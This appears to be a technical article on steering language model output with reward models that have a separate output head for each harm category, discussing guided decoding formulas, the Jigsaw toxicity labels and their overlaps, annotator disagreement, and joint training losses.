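# Reward models with a separate output head for each harm category, and their use in steering text generation

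## Steering a language model with a reward model

A language model writes text one piece at a time. A second model, usually much smaller, can score each possible next piece for a quality such as how toxic it would make the text. Those scores can then raise or lower the chance of each piece being chosen, without changing the language model's parameters. Researchers call this guided decoding, and they call the scoring model a reward model. A reward model can score several kinds of harm at once if it has a separate output head, a small set of final parameters, for each kind. The system's operator could then, in principle, suppress threats much more strongly than insults, or leave obscenity alone.

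In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) trained a reward model with seven heads, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, identity attack, insult, threat and sexually explicit content. When they steered text with it, they used only the toxicity head's scores to choose words. Training the other six heads may still have shaped the layers that all seven share.

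### How a language model picks a token

The pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds more than 20,000 of them. Given a prefix (the prompt plus whatever text the model has generated so far), the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

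p(v | x) = exp(z(v | x)) / Σ_u exp(z(u | x))

Here x is the prefix, v is a candidate next token, z(v | x) is its logit, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The system draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

Most tokens in the vocabulary are poor continuations of any given prefix, and although each is improbable, there are thousands of them. To avoid drawing them, top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from those. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out in its survey of decoding methods that a fixed k excludes good tokens when many are about equally plausible, and includes bad ones when only one or two are plausible. In steering, k also determines the set of tokens among which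 a reward model can shift probability.

One property of softmax matters a good deal for everything that follows. Adding the same number c to every logit changes nothing:

exp(z(v | x) + c) / Σ_u exp(z(u | x) + c) = e^c · exp(z(v | x)) / (e^c · Σ_u exp(z(u | x))) = p(v | x)

The factor e^c appears above and below the line and cancels. Only differences between logits affect the outcome.

### Reward models, backbones and heads

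The usual way to build a reward model is to take a trained language model and add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024, *GenARM*). Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, did this with GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They replaced the layer that computes a logit for every token with a layer that has one output.

The remaining layers, called the backbone, turn a prefix x into a vector h(x) of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). The new layer, called the output head, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In this simplest design, a second head adds only about 768 parameters, and the backbone, which accounts for most of the computation, runs once for all heads. These savings are most of the engineering reason for using one network to score several harms.

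The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where a higher reward is better. In the usual pipeline for training chat models on human feedback, as Xu and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher number. Reward models for steering away from harm more often learn from single texts, each with a rating, such as toxicity between 0 and 1. These models output a harm score, where higher is worse.

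### The basic formula

Guided decoding adds the reward to the logit before softmax:

z′(v | x) = z(v | x) + β · r(v | x), if v is among the top-k candidates

z′(v | x) = −∞, otherwise

The steering weight β sets how strongly the reward r(v | x) affects the logits. For a harm score s(v | x), the formula subtracts β · s(v | x). Some systems use 1 − s as a reward instead. This gives the same token probabilities, because β · (1 − s) differs from −β · s only by the constant β, which softmax cancels. Setting a token's logit to −∞ gives it a probability of exactly zero.

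In an invented example, the three top candidates after the prefix "She told him to" are "leave", "shut" and "wait", with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. A toxicity head scores them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.05, since "shut" probably leads to "shut up". Subtracting β = 4 times each score gives new logits of 1.6, −0.9 and 0.8, and the probabilities become about 65, 5 and 29 per cent.

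Adding β · r to a logit multiplies the token's unnormalized probability by e^(β·r), so the effect depends on the difference in reward between candidates, as Deng and Raffel note. Their detoxification experiments used β values from 10 to 300. These values are large, but a single token may change the score of a whole prefix only slightly. At β = 100, a reward gap of 0.01 between two candidates multiplies their odds by e, or about 2.7, and a gap of 0.05 multiplies them by nearly 150. Raising β to strengthen the steering therefore also amplifies the effect of small errors in a head's scores.

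Two limits follow from the formula. If the prefix is already so harmful that the head scores every candidate at 0.9, steering has no effect, whatever the weight. Troshin and colleagues used this deliberately, training their reward model to give unrelated tokens the same baseline score as the prefix so that it would not change the language model's choice without reason. Steering also cannot bring in a token from outside the top k, so if all k candidates lead somewhere harmful, it can only favour the least harmful. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this dependence on the base model's candidates as a fundamental limitation of sampling-based methods.

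### From gradients to rewards

Guided decoding predates this formula. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), steered text by changing the language model's internal activations. At each step, a small classifier, in one version with only about a thousand parameters per attribute, estimated from those activations whether the text had the desired attribute. The method then computed a gradient, the direction in which to move the activations to make the attribute more likely, and took three to ten small steps in that direction before choosing a token. The paper already described several attributes with separate strengths as a set of "control knobs", and a strength of zero restored the original model.

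In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) found that PPLM slowed generation on the largest GPT-2 model from 0.06 to 3.1 seconds per token. Deng and Raffel later put the overhead at only four times the computation of unsteered generation, but they counted arithmetic operations for a single gradient update, whereas Krause and colleagues measured elapsed time with ten updates.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, left the internals alone and changed only the output probabilities. Their classifier had to judge unfinished text, so they trained it on every prefix of every training example, each with the label of the finished text. What it learned to predict was whether the text would end up with attribute a. Bayes' rule then says how to use the prediction:

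P(v | x, a) ∝ P(v | x) · P(a | x, v)

Taking logarithms gives the basic formula with β = 1 and log P(a | x, v) as the reward. Yang and Klein applied it to the top 200 candidates. They also combined attributes by adding the log-probabilities from separate predictors, which is correct if the attributes are independent given the text so far. To complete rhyming couplets, they used one predictor for metre, one for rhyme and one for the end of the sentence. Of the completions, 44 per cent met all three conditions, against 21 per cent for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM. Independence is plausible for metre and rhyme, but much less obvious for insult and identity attack.

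This kind of classifier must process every candidate separately. Krause and colleagues had already found a way to avoid this. They trained a language model on text that began with a code for its class, such as toxic or non-toxic, and at each generation step ran the model with each code. Applying Bayes' rule to the two sets of probabilities gave a class probability for every token in the vocabulary at once, and generation took 0.095 seconds per token. They raised the class probability to a power ω, which set the strength of the steering.

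In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned two separate language models, an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. The reward for a token was its logit under the expert minus its logit under the anti-expert. They note in a footnote that the formula allows several experts and anti-experts, but they did not try this. Each additional harm would then need at least one more language model, whereas a reward model with a shared backbone needs only another head.

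Deng and Raffel's method, RAD, went back to scoring each candidate as part of the text, but with a score between 0 and 1 instead of a log-probability. Their reward model processes text strictly from left to right, so it can store its computation for the prefix and process only one new token per candidate. They estimated that, with 20 candidates and GPT-2 Small as the reward model, generation took 3.4 times as much computation for GPT-2 Large but only 3 per cent more for LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter model. Troshin and colleagues then reduced the work to a single pass of the reward model per generated token.

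More recent systems also steer generation with reward models, and some use several weights, but none of those described here has a separate head for each harm. Xu and colleagues train a separate reward model for each dimension of preference, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and give each its own coefficient at generation time. *UniARM* (2026) describes a related method that is intended to cover several objectives with one reward model. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses Yang and Klein's approach with a separately weighted penalty on clickbait. In *SyRuP* (2026), a reward head scores every candidate token for how well it fits the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chat model.

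### Why steer at decoding time

An alternative is to train the language model itself on better text or with reinforcement learning. Deng and Raffel argue against this because further training takes a lot of compute for large models, can make the model worse on text unlike the new training data, and must be repeated for each language model, whereas the same reward model can steer many.

The strongest reason to score harm categories separately comes from Xu and colleagues, who note that training-time methods need a new round of training for each set of objectives. A children's homework helper and a tool for crime novelists, for example, need different settings for threats and obscenity. If the category weights are applied during decoding, one language model and one reward model could serve both.

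A drawback of steering is that it makes harmful text less likely but does not prevent it, as Troshin and colleagues say of their own models. Deng and Raffel also acknowledge that earlier methods of this type often did worse than further training, and they set out to close that gap.

The method needs only the language model's logits for the top k tokens at each step, so it doesn't require access to the inside of the network. Log-probabilities work equally well, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token. Liu and colleagues steered a small version of GPT-3 through an interface that returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities, and toxicity fell to about the same level as when they steered GPT-2. If a company's interface returns neither logits nor log-probabilities, only the company can steer the model. It also helps if the reward model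 and the language model split text into tokens in the same way. Deng and Raffel suspect that a mismatch explains why their GPT-2 reward model worked less well on LLaMA.

### The argument for separate heads

The case for one head per harm, each with its own weight, rests on four premises.

1. Labels can separate the harms. A head learns whatever its training labels contain. If people mark nearly the same comments as insulting and as toxic, the insult head and the toxicity head will learn nearly the same score, and two dials will do the work of one.

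2. One network can score all the harms on unfinished text. The backbone has to carry enough information for every head, including those for rare harms, and each head has to predict from half a sentence where the text is heading.

3. The weights act predictably. Raising the weight on threats should reduce threats, and reduce them more the higher it goes, without large and unplanned changes in the other categories or in the quality of the prose. The seven-headed model of Troshin and colleagues cannot settle this, because six of its heads never received a steering weight.

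4. The effects can be measured. Someone has to count threats and identity attacks separately in the generated text, with an instrument other than the reward model that did the steering, and for rare harms that takes a great many samples.

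## Harm categories and the labels that define them

Deng and Raffel trained their toxicity reward models on the Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification dataset, as did Troshin and colleagues, so the dataset is the natural place to test whether labels can separate the harms. The comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the company behind the plugin shut down, it left its archive open, and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, had crowd workers label it. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 1,999,514 comments, with 1,804,874 for training and 97,320 each for validation and testing.

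### What a score between 0 and 1 means

Annotators first rated each comment's overall toxicity as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They also answered questions about subtypes of toxicity, such as insult and threat. The score for a label is the fraction of annotators who assigned it, so a comment that three out of ten annotators call an insult has an insult score of 0.3. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that an annotator who was unsure about a subtype was counted as answering no.

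The score therefore measures agreement among raters rather than severity. A comment that scores 0.3 may be slightly rude, or three people may have found it vicious and seven harmless. The usual cutoff for calling a comment toxic is 0.5. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives two real examples. "Who would read a book by a woman" scores 0.83 for toxicity, although it contains no swear word or slur. A comment asking why someone had assumed that the nurses in a story were women scores 0.

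The scores are also coarse. *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters* (Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) reports 15,855,266 toxicity ratings for the training comments, an average of about nine each. Some comments have far fewer. The example record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* has four annotators, so its score could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Even with ten annotators, chance affects the score considerably. If exactly half of all possible annotators would call a comment an insult, about a third of randomly chosen panels of ten would give it a score of 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher.

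### The seven labels

The table paraphrases the definitions. The definitions of identity attack and insult follow *perspective package*, the documentation of a program that queries Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. The examples are invented and mild.

| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text that could make someone leave a discussion | "Nobody here cares what you think, so stop posting." |
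| Severe toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful text | "Everyone on this site despises you. Get out and stay out." |
| Obscene | Swearing and other crude language | "The new bus timetable is utter crap." |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful text aimed at people because of their identity | "People from that country can't be trusted with money." |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative text about a person or group | "The mayor is a clueless windbag." |
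| Threat | A stated intention to hurt someone | "Say that again and I'll break your nose." |
| Sexual explicit | References to sexual acts or body parts, and other lewd content | "They were having sex in the stationery cupboard." |

These seven labels overlap. Toxicity is the general category, severe toxicity is a higher degree of it, and the other five are kinds of toxicity that can occur in the same comment. Their criteria also differ. Obscenity depends mostly on the words used, identity attack on the target, and threat on what the writer appears to intend.

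### How common each harm is, and how far the labels overlap

Borkan and colleagues report that 8.00 per cent of the training comments are toxic. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) gives subtype counts for the validation comments, of which 7,671, or 7.9 per cent, are toxic. The two shares are so close that the 2024 paper probably also used a cutoff of 0.5. Its categories do not include severe toxicity.

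| Label | Toxic comments with this label | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied correlation with toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 5,769 | 75.2% | 5.93% | 0.86 |
| Identity attack | 664 | 8.7% | 0.68% | 0.28 |
| Obscene | 525 | 6.8% | 0.54% | 0.25 |
| Threat | 224 | 2.9% | 0.23% | 0.16 |
| Sexual explicit | 201 | 2.6% | 0.21% | 0.16 |

The percentages and correlations are calculations from the counts. The correlations assume that every comment with a subtype label is also toxic, which fits the account of Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, in which toxic comments received a further label for the type of abuse. If p is the share of comments that are toxic and q the share with the subtype, the correlation between the two yes-or-no labels is then

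√( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

A value of 1 would mean that the labels always coincide. The correlations between the underlying fractions may be somewhat different.

Insult poses a problem for separate heads because three out of four toxic comments are insults. A toxicity head trained on these comments is therefore largely an insult head, and an operator who raises the weights on both heads penalizes much of the same text twice. The other four labels have much lower correlations, but this is weak evidence that they are independent, because the correlations are low mainly due to the labels' rarity. Even if every threat is toxic, the threat label cannot correlate strongly with toxicity when 97 per cent of toxic comments contain no threat.

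*Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) reports how six of its seven labels overlap among 7,459 toxic comments. Of the 1,590 obscene comments, 95 per cent were also insults, and two thirds of the insults were obscene. These counts give a correlation of 0.74 between obscene and insult. Of the 28 threats, 25 were also insults and 27 were identity attacks. Threat and insult still have a correlation of only 0.08, because there were 80 times as many insults as threats, so the low figure does not show that the two labels are independent.

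A threat head trained on such data would have almost no examples of a threat without an identity attack, so training would do little to teach it to respond to the violence and ignore the hatred. The overlap is probably smaller in ordinary news comments, since identity attacks made up 60 per cent of the toxic comments in this set but under 9 per cent of those in Jigsaw's. Still, overlap among the positive examples should concern anyone who builds a threat head, and a table of correlations would not reveal it.

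The subtypes also don't cover every toxic comment. The five counts from the validation comments add up to 7,383, so at least 288 toxic comments have none of the five labels, and more do if some comments have more than one. An operator who drops the general toxicity head and relies on the specific ones would miss these comments.

### Severe toxicity is a degree of toxicity

Severe toxicity overlaps with toxicity by construction. According to the Hugging Face page for the public classifier *unbiased toxic roberta*, a "Toxic" comment is "somewhat likely" to make a reader leave a discussion, and a "Very Toxic" one is "very likely" to. The toxicity score is the fraction of annotators who choose either rating, and the severe toxicity score is the fraction who choose "Very Toxic", so severe toxicity can never exceed toxicity. If three annotators out of ten choose "Very Toxic", four choose "Toxic"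 and three choose something else, the toxicity score is 0.7 and the severe toxicity score is 0.3.

A little algebra shows what a separate weight would do. Let V be the fraction of annotators who chose "Very Toxic" and T the fraction who chose "Toxic". With steering weights β_tox and β_sev, the total penalty is

β_tox · (V + T) + β_sev · V = (β_tox + β_sev) · V + β_tox · T

The severe toxicity weight adds an extra penalty for each "Very Toxic" vote. This is reasonable because it lets a system tolerate rudeness while suppressing very toxic text, but it controls the intensity of harm and doesn't add a new harm category.

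### Why a rare label gives a weak head

If the validation rates hold for the training comments, the training set contains roughly 107,000 toxic insults and 4,200 toxic threats. A threat head can learn something from 4,200 examples, but they have to cover every way of threatening someone, and a head that always outputs zero is correct for 99.8 per cent of comments.

When a harm category is rare, a head's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose a threat head flags 90 per cent of threats and only 1 per cent of everything else. On the 97,320 validation comments, it would correctly flag about 202 threats and wrongly flag about 971 other comments, so five out of six alarms would be false. A steering weight amplifies correct and false alarms equally.

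Rarity also makes the scores small. Deng and Raffel trained their model to minimize the squared difference between its output and the label, so its best output for a prefix is the average label of the texts that begin with that prefix. If one in twenty continuations becomes a threat labeled 0.6, half become insults labeled 0.6, and all other labels are 0, the best outputs are 0.03 for threats and 0.3 for insults. The same β would then shift the logits ten times as far for insults as for threats, so using the same steering weight for both categories would not control them equally.

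### When annotators disagree

Annotators disagree partly because some are careless and partly because they have different opinions about what counts as harm. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* calls toxic content inherently subjective and contrasts it with spam, for which a company can rely on expert raters.

Marchiori Manerba and colleagues sorted 8,034 Jigsaw annotators, each of whom had rated at least ten comments, into six groups by how well their ratings matched the combined labels for comments that mentioned various identities. One group of 1,044 people agreed poorly with the combined labels whatever identity the comment mentioned. Three smaller groups agreed fairly well in general but much less on one identity, which differed for each group: mental disability, women and Buddhists. The analysis is preliminary, and many annotators had seen few comments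 about any given identity. But if disagreement clusters like this, hiring more annotators from the same pool would make the average steadier but not neutral, so the head would learn the pool's prevailing view more precisely.

One remedy is to keep each group's ratings separate. *Modeling subjectivity* describes how researchers collected ratings for 25,500 of the Civil Comments texts from an LGBTQ group, an African-American group and a general US group. One could train an identity attack head on the ratings of the people the comments target. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 1,983 posts from an earlier Jigsaw dataset and found that five annotations per post were enough to capture meaningful patterns of disagreement and help distinguish them from error. Most Jigsaw comments have enough ratings by that standard, but a head trained only on the average cannot learn these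 patterns, because an average of 0.5 can result either from two groups with different views or from a random split.

The instructions given to raters also affect the labels. In *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021) used "Peter is an idiot" as a test item for open toxicity. Raters got it wrong 43 per cent of the time under an early version of the instructions. The error rate fell to 5 per cent after the researchers added two questions that asked raters to think about open and hidden offence beforehand.

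### Two hard cases

A language model summarizing an employment tribunal might write "The foreman called him a ___ every morning", with an ethnic slur in the gap. The obscene head could reasonably give this sentence a raised score, because its label concerns the words themselves. The identity attack, insult and threat heads should score it low, because the writer is reporting an attack, not making one. The right toxicity score is debatable, because toxicity is defined by whether readers would leave the discussion, and some would leave at the sight of the slur.

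A head trained on these labels would probably learn to treat a slur as harmful even when the text only reports it. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, annotators did not see the comment to which a text was replying, so they often had to guess whether the writer was quoting or attacking. Even if they guessed right, texts that use a slur to attack someone are likely to outnumber texts that report one, so the easiest rule for a head to learn is that any text containing the slur is harmful.

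Borkan and colleagues measured this effect for words that are not slurs. They tested an early version of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier on simple template sentences. When they compared a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" with a toxic sentence about something else, the classifier gave the harmless one the higher score 57 per cent of the time. A later version, trained with added harmless examples containing such words, made this mistake 9 per cent of the time, though the two versions differed much less on real comments of all lengths. The labels are skewed in the same direction, with 28 per cent of comments that mention homosexuality labelled toxic, against 8 per cent of all comments. In decoding, a head with this association can push a language model away from mentioning the group at all.

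The opposite case is a threat in polite language: "Your daughter walks to school alone, doesn't she? It would be a shame if something happened. Do take care." The threat and toxicity heads should both respond strongly, while the obscene, insult, identity attack and sexual explicit heads should not respond. A separate threat head would be most valuable for this kind of text, because a filter for rude language would let it through.

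The labels are weakest for veiled threats. Nario and colleagues found that raters often missed them even after the preparatory questions, and improved only when the instructions included a table of threat types with examples. In the original Jigsaw labelling, annotators who were unsure whether such a comment was a threat were counted as answering no. A head trained on those labels would learn to associate threats with words like "kill" and "break".

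Nario and colleagues then tried to repair the labels. They picked about 50,000 Jigsaw comments with signs of identity attack but toxicity scores of 0.4 or lower, and asked raters to look for hidden offence. Of the individual ratings, 38 per cent were "covertly offensive" and another 11 per cent "overtly offensive", although the usual cutoff treats these comments as non-toxic. Training on the new labels roughly doubled the average score that a classifier gave to covertly toxic comments, from 0.21 to 0.44, but barely helped it tell them from other comments. Given one comment of each kind, the retrained classifier ranked them correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a classifier trained only on the ordinary toxicity labels and 50 per cent for chance. On a separate set of social media posts, the retrained classifier scored 78 per cent and the ordinary one 67 per cent.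 On this evidence, new labels help, but a threat head that recognizes politely worded threats is still a long way off.

### Harmful wording and harmful information

All seven Jigsaw labels describe how people talk to and about each other. Calm, polite instructions for making a nerve agent would score close to zero on all of them. This is a serious gap for a chatbot, and category sets made for chatbot output are quite different.

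*BeaverTails* (2023), by Ji and colleagues, labels question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories. Some resemble Jigsaw's, such as hate speech and sexually explicit content. Others concern what the answer would help someone do, such as financial crime, privacy violation, and drugs and weapons. The labels must apply to the pair because an answer like "about two spoonfuls" is harmless after a question about sugar but dangerous after one about poison. Its successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), has 19 categories and a separate three-level severity scale. This is a cleaner design than Jigsaw's, which treats severity as another label alongside the kinds of harm. Meta's Llama Guard 4 (2025), a model that checks chatbot prompts and answers, uses 14 categories, including indiscriminate weapons, defamation, elections and unqualified specialist advice, but none for rudeness itself.

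The difference between harmful wording and harmful information matters when steering one token at a time. Harmful wording often depends on a few tokens, and a reward model can lower their probability when they come up. Harmful information is spread over a whole passage, in which each token, such as "heat" or "mixture", may be harmless by itself. A head for weapons instructions would have to detect from the prefix where the answer is heading. By then, every reasonable next token may score about equally badly, leaving no better option to steer toward. Steering with separate heads is therefore easier for the kind of harm Jigsaw labels, and success there would not necessarily carry over to the chatbot categories.

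### Scores and preferences

When people choose between two answers instead of rating single texts, the usual way to train the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward. If A's reward is higher by 1, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward from this kind of training has no natural zero. A Jigsaw-style score of 0.02 means that hardly anyone would object to a text. A reward of 0.02 means nothing until there is another answer to compare it with, and the preferred answer may itself be harmful if both were bad.

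The missing zero matters little for decoding, because softmax also depends only on differences. A bigger problem for separate heads is that a single choice mixes the harms together. Suppose answer A contains an insult and answer B a veiled threat, and the annotator picks A as less harmful. The choice shows that this annotator minds the threat more, but not how threatening B is or how insulting A is. It also includes a trade-off between the two harms that separate steering weights are supposed to leave to the operator.

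BeaverTails annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled the harm categories separately from both rankings. To train one head per harm from preferences alone, annotators would have to compare each pair of answers once for every category, and most pairs would tie on rare harms such as threats.

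## One shared network with several heads

Each Jigsaw comment has seven scores, and a reward model with seven heads learns to predict all of them. The architecture is simple, but training is harder because the heads for common and rare harms all change the same backbone.

### From text to seven scores

The reward model splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector. Each layer of the backbone then updates every vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the vector at the final token carries information from the whole text, and this vector is h(x). Head i takes the dot product of h(x) with its own weights w_i, which is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, and adds a constant b_i:

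s_i(x) = w_i · h(x) + b_i

In a simplified example, a backbone might output a vector h(x) of three numbers, where the first is high for contempt, the second for violence and the third for speaking directly to the reader. "Say that again and I'll break your nose" might give h(x) = (0.3, 0.9, 0.8). A threat head with weights (0, 0.6, 0.3) and constant −0.1 would output 0.54 + 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.68. An insult head with weights (0.8, 0, 0.2) and the same constant would output 0.30. The numbers in a real backbone seldom have such clear meanings, but the heads still can't separate a threat from an insult, whatever their weights, if nothing in h(x) distinguishes the two.

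Seven such heads on GPT-2 Small have 5,383 parameters in total, about 0.004 per cent of the model.

A head can also have more than one output. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation classifier that covers Singlish (Singapore's variety of English), has six category heads, each of which can give two probabilities. The first is the probability that the text reaches a lower level of harm, such as discriminatory statements, and the second is the probability that it reaches a higher level, such as hate speech. The second can never exceed the first. This design would suit Jigsaw's toxicity and severe toxicity labels.

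A different design uses one head to choose among all categories. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses such a head with 16 labels, including "none", and applies softmax so that the 16 probabilities add up to 1. This works for naming the main risk in a text but is a poor fit for steering with a separate weight for each category. If a sentence is both an insult and a threat, the two labels share the probability, so a stronger insult lowers the threat score.

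*Exploring multi-task multi-lingual learning of transformer models for hate speech* (2021) describes a third option, in which one output predicts a whole combination of labels, such as "offensive, hateful and targeted". The paper presents this as a way to help subtasks with little data. However, seven yes-or-no labels have up to 128 combinations, and many would have hardly any examples.

### How many outputs RAD has

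Published descriptions of RAD's toxicity model differ on how many outputs it has. Deng and Raffel's appendix describes a final layer with one output. In a passage that follows Deng and Raffel's set-up, Troshin and colleagues write that they trained on seven responses "like previous work".

The released model supports the second account. IBM's *RAD*, which documents a reimplementation, includes code that downloads Deng and Raffel's toxicity model and loads it into a GPT-2 network with seven outputs, which a note in the code describes as seven toxicity classification heads. PyTorch, the library the code uses, stops with an error when a saved layer and its destination differ in size, so a model with one output would not load. Although this is IBM's code and not Deng and Raffel's training script, it is hard to explain unless the released model has seven outputs.

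The appendix passage is about the amount of computation, which six more outputs would hardly change. By Deng and Raffel's estimates, the reward model performs about 170 million arithmetic operations per candidate token, and the extra outputs would add about 9,200. The passage may also describe their sentiment model, which needs only one output.

During generation, IBM's code uses only the first of the seven outputs, limits it to the range from 0 to 1, and subtracts the result from 1 to get the reward. RAD's toxicity model therefore resembles the later one by Troshin and colleagues, which also has seven heads and steers with only one. To test separate weights, one could replace the first output of the released model with a weighted sum of all seven.

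The limit on the range could then cause a problem. If a threat head gives three candidates raw scores of −0.01, −0.002 and 0.004, the code turns the first two into 0, so steering treats them the same. The problem is probably smaller for the toxicity head, because toxicity scores are higher on average.

### The joint loss

To train all heads together, one adds up their errors. The general form is

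L = Σ_i λ_i · (1/N_i) · Σ_x m_i(x) · E(s_i(x), y_i(x))

y_i(x) is the label of text x for category i, and E measures how far the head's score is from that label. The mask m_i(x) is 1 if the label exists and 0 otherwise, and N_i is the number of texts labeled for category i. The loss weight λ_i determines how much category i counts during training. It is separate from the steering weight β_i, which the operator chooses later and can change at any time.

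RAD uses squared error, E = (s − y)². Many classifiers use cross-entropy instead:

E = −y · log s − (1 − y) · log(1 − s)

Cross-entropy requires s to be between 0 and 1, so the head passes its dot product u through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). Both errors are smallest on average when the score equals the average label, so either works with Jigsaw's fractional labels.

Squared error and cross-entropy differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Suppose every annotator calls a comment a threat, so its label is 1. If a head lowers its score for the comment from 0.1 to 0.01, the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, but the cross-entropy doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. This favours cross-entropy for rare harms, whose scores are mostly close to zero. Squared error is a particularly poor choice with a sigmoid output. When such a head scores a real threat at 0.01, the correction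 to the sigmoid's input, u, is about 50 times smaller than with cross-entropy, so the head is slow to correct its worst mistakes.

#### Giving rare harms more weight

With equal loss weights, common categories contribute most of the total loss. A head that always outputs the average of a yes-or-no label has a mean squared error of p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts with the label. At the rates in Jigsaw's validation comments, that is about 0.056 for insults and 0.0023 for threats. Insults therefore contribute about 24 times as much to the loss at the start of training, and the backbone changes mostly to reduce the error on insults.

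The same calculation shows why a low error is not enough reason to trust a head for a rare category. Deng and Raffel report a final squared error of 0.0147 for their toxicity reward model, but a threat head that gave every text the same score could have a much lower error.

Setting λ to 24 for threats would balance the two categories at the start but also multiply the effect of every mislabelled threat. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) uses a milder weighting. Its classifier has a main head for six kinds of toxic intent and two additional heads, for threats and extremism, whose losses count double. The main head uses focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the head gave the correct answer. An example with p = 0.9 counts for 1 per cent of its usual loss and one with p = 0.1 for 81 per cent, so training concentrates on the examples the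 head gets wrong.

Making a classifier more sensitive to a rare harm usually causes more false alarms. *Deep Multi-Task Models for Misogyny Identification and Categorization on Arabic Social Media* (2022) reports results for 23 threats of violence. Its percentages imply that one setting found 12 of them with 9 false alarms, while another found 15 with 16 false alarms. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed threats and false alarms, were almost equal at 0.55 and 0.56. If used for steering, the second setting would suppress more threats but also more harmless text.

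Extra weight also adds no new information about what threats look like. A developer needs more examples for that, and random sampling finds few. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.017 per cent of sampled prompts to OpenAI's models contained hateful content with threats, or about one in 5,900. They built a moderation model for eight harm categories and chose the next texts for people to label partly at random and partly by the model's scores, taking some that scored high in a category and some that scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This found up to 22 times as many harmful examples and improved performance on rare categories by up to a factor of ten.

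Markov and colleagues also used a language model to generate artificial examples. After they added 69,000 curated sentences that paired negative descriptions with either identity groups or objects, such as a "black blanket", the average precision for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. But performance fell when they added twice as much unchecked artificial text as they had labelled data. They suspect that errors in the unchecked text caused the drop.

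#### When labels are missing

The mask m_i lets a developer combine datasets with different labels, for example by training the insult head on Jigsaw comments and a weapons head on BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers. Each text trains only the heads it has labels for. Without the mask, the developer would have to fill in the missing labels, and filling them with zeros would train the weapons head to treat every Jigsaw comment as harmless, even though Jigsaw has no weapons labels.

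In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train two heads on different sources of labels. One linear head learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and a second learns to predict ratings for several attributes, using squared error. The total loss is the sum of the two heads' losses, and the two heads can be trained on different texts.

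One risk is that a head may have to score kinds of text it never saw in training. In *Same Same, But Different* (2023), a toxicity classifier has one branch per demographic group, and each branch is trained on the posts that target its group. If such a branch were used in decoding, it would also have to score text about everyone else.

The second problem is that the backbone may learn which dataset a text comes from instead of how harmful it is. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did badly on their own traffic, where texts were usually much longer. They added a head that predicts which of the two sources a text came from, and trained the backbone to make that prediction fail. This improved results on their traffic.

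### How the heads affect each other

When training corrects the backbone, it combines the corrections from all heads. For one fully labelled text and squared error, leaving out the 1/N_i factors, the gradient of the loss with respect to the backbone's vector is

∂L/∂h(x) = 2 · Σ_i λ_i · (s_i(x) − y_i(x)) · w_i

Training moves the shared vector h(x) against the gradient of the loss, so each head pushes h(x) along that head's weights w_i, in proportion to the head's error and loss weight.

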